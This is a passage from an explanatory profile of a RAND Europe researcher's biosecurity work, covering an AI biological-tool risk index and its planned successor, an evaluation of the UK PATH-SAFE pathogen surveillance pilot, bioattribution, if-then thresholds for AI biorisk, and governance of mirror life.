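These experiments tested language models, however, so they neither confirm nor refute ratings of specialised biological tools. The evidence on those tools is mostly about what they can produce. Researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. But Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experiments to confirm it. They stressed that making a new sequence, making a living organism and making a dangerous one are separate achievements.

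People who agree on these facts can still differ about when to act. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argued for building layers of defence before AI-enabled bioweapons become "undeniably advanced". Guerra works at RAND, so this isn't an independent endorsement of the index, but the reasoning is sound. If governments wait for proof that a tool can help to cause a pandemic, they may not get it until the tool has helped to cause one. But the same reasoning could justify restricting almost anything, so somebody has to set priorities. A rough index is useful for doing that, even when it is weak evidence of harm.

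Other evidence for alarm also rests largely on judgement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) ran an exercise about a fictional pandemic that AI had helped to cause, and reported that experts found the scenario plausible and deeply concerning. Such exercises are useful for finding gaps in preparation, but they are a poor way to estimate how likely the event is.

### How others have used it

The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cited the index within weeks of its publication. The 2026 edition repeated its findings that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. The passage leaves out that these are percentages of 57 and 13 tools, so a reader could easily imagine hundreds of dangerous tools.

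That report also cites another study, which surveyed 375 biological AI tools and found that only 3%, or about 11, had any safeguards. This is better evidence that developers rarely protect these tools than anything in the index, because the sample is larger and the question is simpler.

On the Digital Watch panel, a speaker praised RAND Europe for using a structured set of questions to assess tools before release. In fact, the index mostly describes tools already in circulation, though the same questions would work on an unreleased one. The speaker also warned against treating open source as a danger in itself, because poorer countries depend on it, and preferred rules that vary with a tool's capability. The index fits that approach fairly well if users consider the capability score separately from the combined rating.

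RAND has since recommended controls. Its August 2026 report proposed nine strategies, including protecting biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

### The planned successor

RAND itself describes existing assessments as "mostly static and descriptive". It plans to address this with the Risk Index Observatory (RIO), which Zakaria introduced at the end of her talk. RIO would assess new tools as they appear and warn governments early about the most worrying ones. RAND was still developing it in August 2026.

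The plan is for software to eventually search the web for new tools. A specialised language model would read their technical descriptions and make a first selection, and experts would review the tools that seemed important. This should stop the results from becoming outdated, at least if the experts can keep up. It won't by itself solve the problem of evidence, because technical descriptions contain only what the developers knew and chose to write down. The software would probably miss a dangerous ability that the developers never noticed.

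RAND intends to publish summaries on a public website and share the detailed assessments only with "trusted government audiences". Officials would then have the information they need to act on a rating, which the public index doesn't provide. Independent scientists would still be unable to check the ratings unless RAND shared the detailed assessments with them too.

The other half of the project is a calculator for developers. They would enter a tool's characteristics and their plans for releasing it, and get back an estimate of the risk with suggestions for voluntary safeguards. Of everything in RIO, the calculator follows most directly from Zakaria's argument that an open release is irreversible, because it could influence the decision before the tool is released. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate. The estimate would depend on developers' own answers, and a team eager to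 publish has an obvious reason to understate what its tool can do.

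## What has her other biosecurity work advised governments to do?

Zakaria's biosecurity work outside the Global Risk Index covers topics from food poisoning to organisms that don't exist yet. Most of its advice to governments is about organisation. It recommends that departments share what they learn about pathogens, that officials decide in advance which test results call for action, and that somebody take charge of governing mirror-image biology while the field is at an early stage.

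### PATH-SAFE: tracking germs by their genomes

PATH-SAFE (Pathogen Surveillance in Agriculture, Food and Environment) was a British pilot programme on foodborne germs and antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Much of it relied on genomic surveillance, in which laboratories read the complete genomes of bacteria from, say, a patient, a chicken and a river. If two genomes are nearly identical, the bacteria probably share a recent source. This work is closer to everyday public health than to defence against weapons, but detecting deliberate contamination of food would probably require the same samples and databases.

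The programme began in 2021 with £19.2 million from the Treasury. The Food Standards Agency coordinated it with health, farming and environment bodies from across the UK. They built a platform for analysing genomic data, sampled food and wastewater, traced the sources of *E. coli* in Scotland, assessed portable diagnostic devices and worked on a method for monitoring resistance in the environment.

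The agency hired RAND Europe to evaluate the programme. *Evaluation of the PATH-SAFE programme* (Zakaria, Smith and colleagues, 2023) set out the evaluation plan, and *PATH-SAFE Phase 1 Evaluation Report* (Zakaria, Parkinson and colleagues, 2024) covered the period to March 2024. The researchers examined how well the programme was run and whether it had improved surveillance in the UK.

The second question is difficult because many other things influence surveillance, and the team could not compare the UK with and without PATH-SAFE. They used contribution analysis, in which evaluators write down how a programme is supposed to produce its results, collect evidence for and against each step, and judge whether the programme plausibly helped, without trying to credit it with the whole change. The team tested three claims: that the programme's processes led departments to collaborate, that its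 data platform made sharing easier, and that the programme as a whole produced a nationally connected system. They rated each claim red, amber or green and put more weight on findings that several kinds of source supported.

Their evidence came from programme documents, published literature, 41 interviews, four case studies and a workshop with 20 people working in surveillance. Thirty-one of the interviews were with the programme's own managers and delivery partners, and only four were with end users. In the second round, the team also had trouble reaching senior officials outside two of the agencies involved. These officials were among the intended users of the results. The workshop partly made up for this.

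### A well-run programme with no lasting effect yet

The text that the Food Standards Agency published is positive about the programme's management, describing its funding as sufficient and its structure as sound, although some partners found the reporting too time-consuming. The main complaint was that Treasury rules required the programme to spend each year's allocation within that year and return the rest, so a project could lose its funds if buying or hiring something was delayed. The one-year funding periods also made it harder to recruit staff.

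Data sharing was a bigger problem. Partners worried about privacy and commercial secrets, and they recorded the background details of their samples in different ways. A single agreement for the whole programme was not feasible, so each project negotiated its own, which slowed some of the work and may have duplicated effort. Some projects never got the clinical data they had expected. This affects the programme's purpose, because a genome from a river is much less useful if nobody can compare it with genomes from patients.

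The team found that PATH-SAFE had produced useful knowledge and that recent policy documents cited it, but that it had not yet changed policy or led to sustained changes in surveillance. They said it was too early to expect much, since the programme had started late and was still running.

Zakaria's 2021 commentary proposed evaluating research infrastructure only every 10 to 15 years. PATH-SAFE was largely infrastructure, and her team had to assess it after about three years, so the finding of no lasting effect is weak evidence that the programme failed. The evidence on how it was run is stronger. Much of that evidence came from insiders, but they had little reason to invent complaints about annual budgets or missing data.

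The team made four main recommendations to the programme:

- Combine the lessons of the separate projects and say which methods should, or should not, become routine.
- Ask decision-makers what they need to know and write short documents that answer them.
- Plan how each activity will lead to a benefit, and use the plan to decide what deserves more money.
- Bring the surveillance community together on problems that no single programme can solve, data sharing above all.

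These four recommendations are sensible, but they are all addressed to PATH-SAFE, a pilot programme with little power to make other organisations share data. None of them is for the Treasury to change the annual budgets that the team had identified as a cause of trouble.

The programme got another £4.7 million, about half of it from its partners, and continued until March 2025. It did not ask for money to continue the work on resistance in the environment. *PATH-SAFE Final Evaluation Report* (Parkinson, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), which lists Zakaria last of six authors, assessed the programme's last year. According to the Food Standards Agency, this second evaluation added a survey that included people outside the programme. By September 2025, PATH-SAFE had ended at a total cost of £24 million, and the agency was preparing a new initiative (Food Safety Magazine, *Four-Year UK Foodborne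 Pathogen Surveillance Program Concludes, FSA to Launch New Initiative*, 2025).

### Bioattribution

Bioattribution aims to establish whether a suspicious outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and which laboratory or group was responsible. Investigators can compare the agent's genome with those of known strains, but a match rarely identifies a culprit by itself, so they also need laboratory records, witnesses and intelligence. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on American biosecurity, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat attribution as a form of deterrence, since an attacker who expects to be identified has more to lose.

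The only public information about Zakaria's work on this for the Ministry of Defence is a line in her EBRC biography that mentions "workflows and capacity building".

### Paris: agreeing on triggers in advance

RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative held a workshop on AI in Paris on 11 February 2025. About 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions filled in questionnaires beforehand, then met for three sessions on risk thresholds and safeguards, research priorities, and ways to work together. Zakaria co-wrote the proceedings, which record the participants' views.

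Attal-Juncqua and colleagues started from the point that existing rules, including the Biological Weapons Convention, on which Zakaria advises, predate current AI. They also noted that neither scientists nor policymakers knew how capable the most advanced models were in biology, or how much harm those models could enable.

Participants wanted thresholds to rely less on broad scenarios and more on measurable indicators. They strongly supported "if–then" frameworks, which tie a particular finding to a response agreed in advance. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, its developer must restrict access before releasing it. Nobody has to calculate the probability of an attack, which may be impossible, before acting. But the framework depends on the quality of the test that triggers the response, and someone still has to decide how much help to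 a novice is too much.

The research priorities reported by Attal-Juncqua and colleagues include shared methods of measuring what AI adds to the risk, and "proxy environments" in which researchers can study routes to misuse without doing anything dangerous. Participants wanted to test both general and specialised AI tools, including in scenarios where misuse disrupts healthcare or public infrastructure. They favoured access controls, secure computing and audits as safeguards, and wanted AI developers and biosecurity specialists to exchange warnings in ways that protect private information.

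Their eight proposed actions combine two approaches to international cooperation. One is to form "coalitions of the willing", small groups of countries or organisations that can move quickly. The other is to find focal points in bodies such as the World Health Organization and develop international standards. Both can be useful, but they can conflict, because countries outside a coalition may not accept standards it wrote without them. The participants came from advanced industrial economies, but many other countries also make biological AI tools.

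RAND's public summaries list themes and points of agreement but omit how many participants supported each point and any disagreements. Agreement among 25 invited people on "responsible innovation" or better coordination is not very informative. Support for if–then thresholds is more interesting because it commits people to something specific that could prove inconvenient.

### Useful molecules, dangerous organisms

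Zakaria's most recent subject is mirror biology. Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and life uses only one of each. Natural DNA and RNA are right-handed, and natural proteins are left-handed. Chemists can already make the opposite versions. A mirror organism, such as a mirror bacterium, would be built entirely from them. None exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, a RAND paper (Glickstein, 2026), estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

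Mirror molecules are attractive as medicines partly because the enzymes that quickly break down a natural peptide (a short protein) can't act on its mirror image. The drug therefore lasts longer, and patients need fewer doses. Mirror peptides also cause fewer allergic reactions because the immune system often fails to interact with them, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025).

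The same properties would be alarming in a bacterium. The immune system might not recognise it, most medicines might not work on it, and the viruses and other predators that limit natural bacteria would probably not attack it. Unlike a drug molecule, which eventually disappears, a bacterium that found enough food could multiply and spread through people, animals, plants and ecosystems, and there would be no obvious way to remove it.

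In December 2024 an international group of scientists published a long technical report on these dangers and an article in *Science*. They called their analysis uncertain. Most of them had been sceptical at first, and some had worked towards mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

### Where to draw the line, and who would hold it

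Zakaria is first author, with six co-authors, of *Mirror Biology Research: Implications for Operational Governance* (2026), which RAND lists among its publications. According to Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026), a summary on a discussion website, the paper's main criticism is that people recognise mirror biology as a governance problem but make no "concerted effort to govern it". The paper proposes a preliminary framework to close that gap.

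The complaint is fair as a point about concerted action, but some organisations had already acted separately. The Biologist reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for work aimed at mirror life, that a British research funder now lists mirror biology in its guidance on misuse, and that a UNESCO committee has called for a moratorium. These measures don't form a system, because they cover different people and may define what is off limits differently.

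It is hard to define which research to restrict. The simplest rule would go by a project's purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends that public and private funders refuse any project that aims to create mirror bacteria, but not restrict work on mirror molecules. It argues that little would be lost, because chemists can make the molecules by ordinary synthesis, without any mirror organism. However, a laboratory could develop most of the parts of a mirror cell for other reasons without breaking this rule.

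A stricter rule would prohibit a particular component. The mirror ribosome was one candidate for a red line at a 2026 National Academies workshop, requested by a fund that the scientists behind the warning use to convene discussions. A ribosome builds a cell's proteins. A mirror version could make long mirror proteins that are laborious to produce chemically, which would be valuable for medicine, but a mirror cell would need one too. One laboratory has already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA and has developed parts of a mirror ribosome, according to *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* in Issues in Science and Technology.

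In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a physical scientist affiliated with RAND argued that research should stop well short of creating a mirror organism. The writer admitted that this limit might rule out useful science and seem excessive by the standards applied to other hazards, but thought the scale of the possible catastrophe could justify the loss.

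For now, funders are the most realistic enforcers. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that mirror bacteria are probably more than ten years away, but that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion could produce them sooner. Few laboratories could raise that much without a major backer, so the main funders could hinder the work by refusing to support it. Their refusal would not stop a government or a rich company that wanted to go ahead, and it will matter less as the techniques get cheaper.

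RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) came out on 31 July 2026, less than three weeks before Zakaria's paper, and deals with governments more directly. RAND describes the aim as preventing mirror life "by anyone, anywhere". The strategy recommends that the United States commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. This differs from ordinary arms-race reasoning, but it makes sense because nobody could aim or recall the organism, so having a second one would protect no one. The strategy also recommends starting on laws, treaties and diplomacy in parallel, because these take years, and treats preparing countermeasures as a secondary, constrained contingency.

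The strategy, which covers what a powerful state should do to prevent the final product, is compatible with Zakaria's paper, which covers the lack of mechanisms for governing the research. However, neither is independent support for the other, because Matthew Nicotra and Gerald Epstein worked on both.

### Is it too early for restrictions?

Some researchers think it is too early to regulate mirror life. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, a briefing for American legislators, reports doubts about calling for a moratorium before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat. At the National Academies workshop, one speaker considered it premature even to identify measures for reducing the risk. A rule written now could block the wrong step, since nobody knows which step will be decisive, and it could discourage research on medicines.

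A ban would also be much easier to introduce today, when few people have anything to lose, than if a mirror ribosome became the basis of an industry. Waiting for a documented threat is a poor plan if the first good evidence would be a living mirror bacterium.

Audience polls at a workshop in Washington in October 2025 suggest that many people accept part of both arguments. According to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, 27% favoured prohibition, 31% opposed it and 42% were unsure, yet 80% wanted governments to start considering rules. These answers are consistent, because a government can prepare rules without banning anything yet. The attendees weren't a representative sample of scientists or the public.

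The objection about timing is much stronger against a ban on mirror ribosomes than against a refusal to fund whole mirror bacteria. Refusing funding would stop almost no current research, and funders could reverse the decision if the fears proved wrong. A ban on mirror ribosomes would end ongoing work with plausible medical uses, so it needs better evidence about how much closer these ribosomes would bring researchers to making a living mirror cell.
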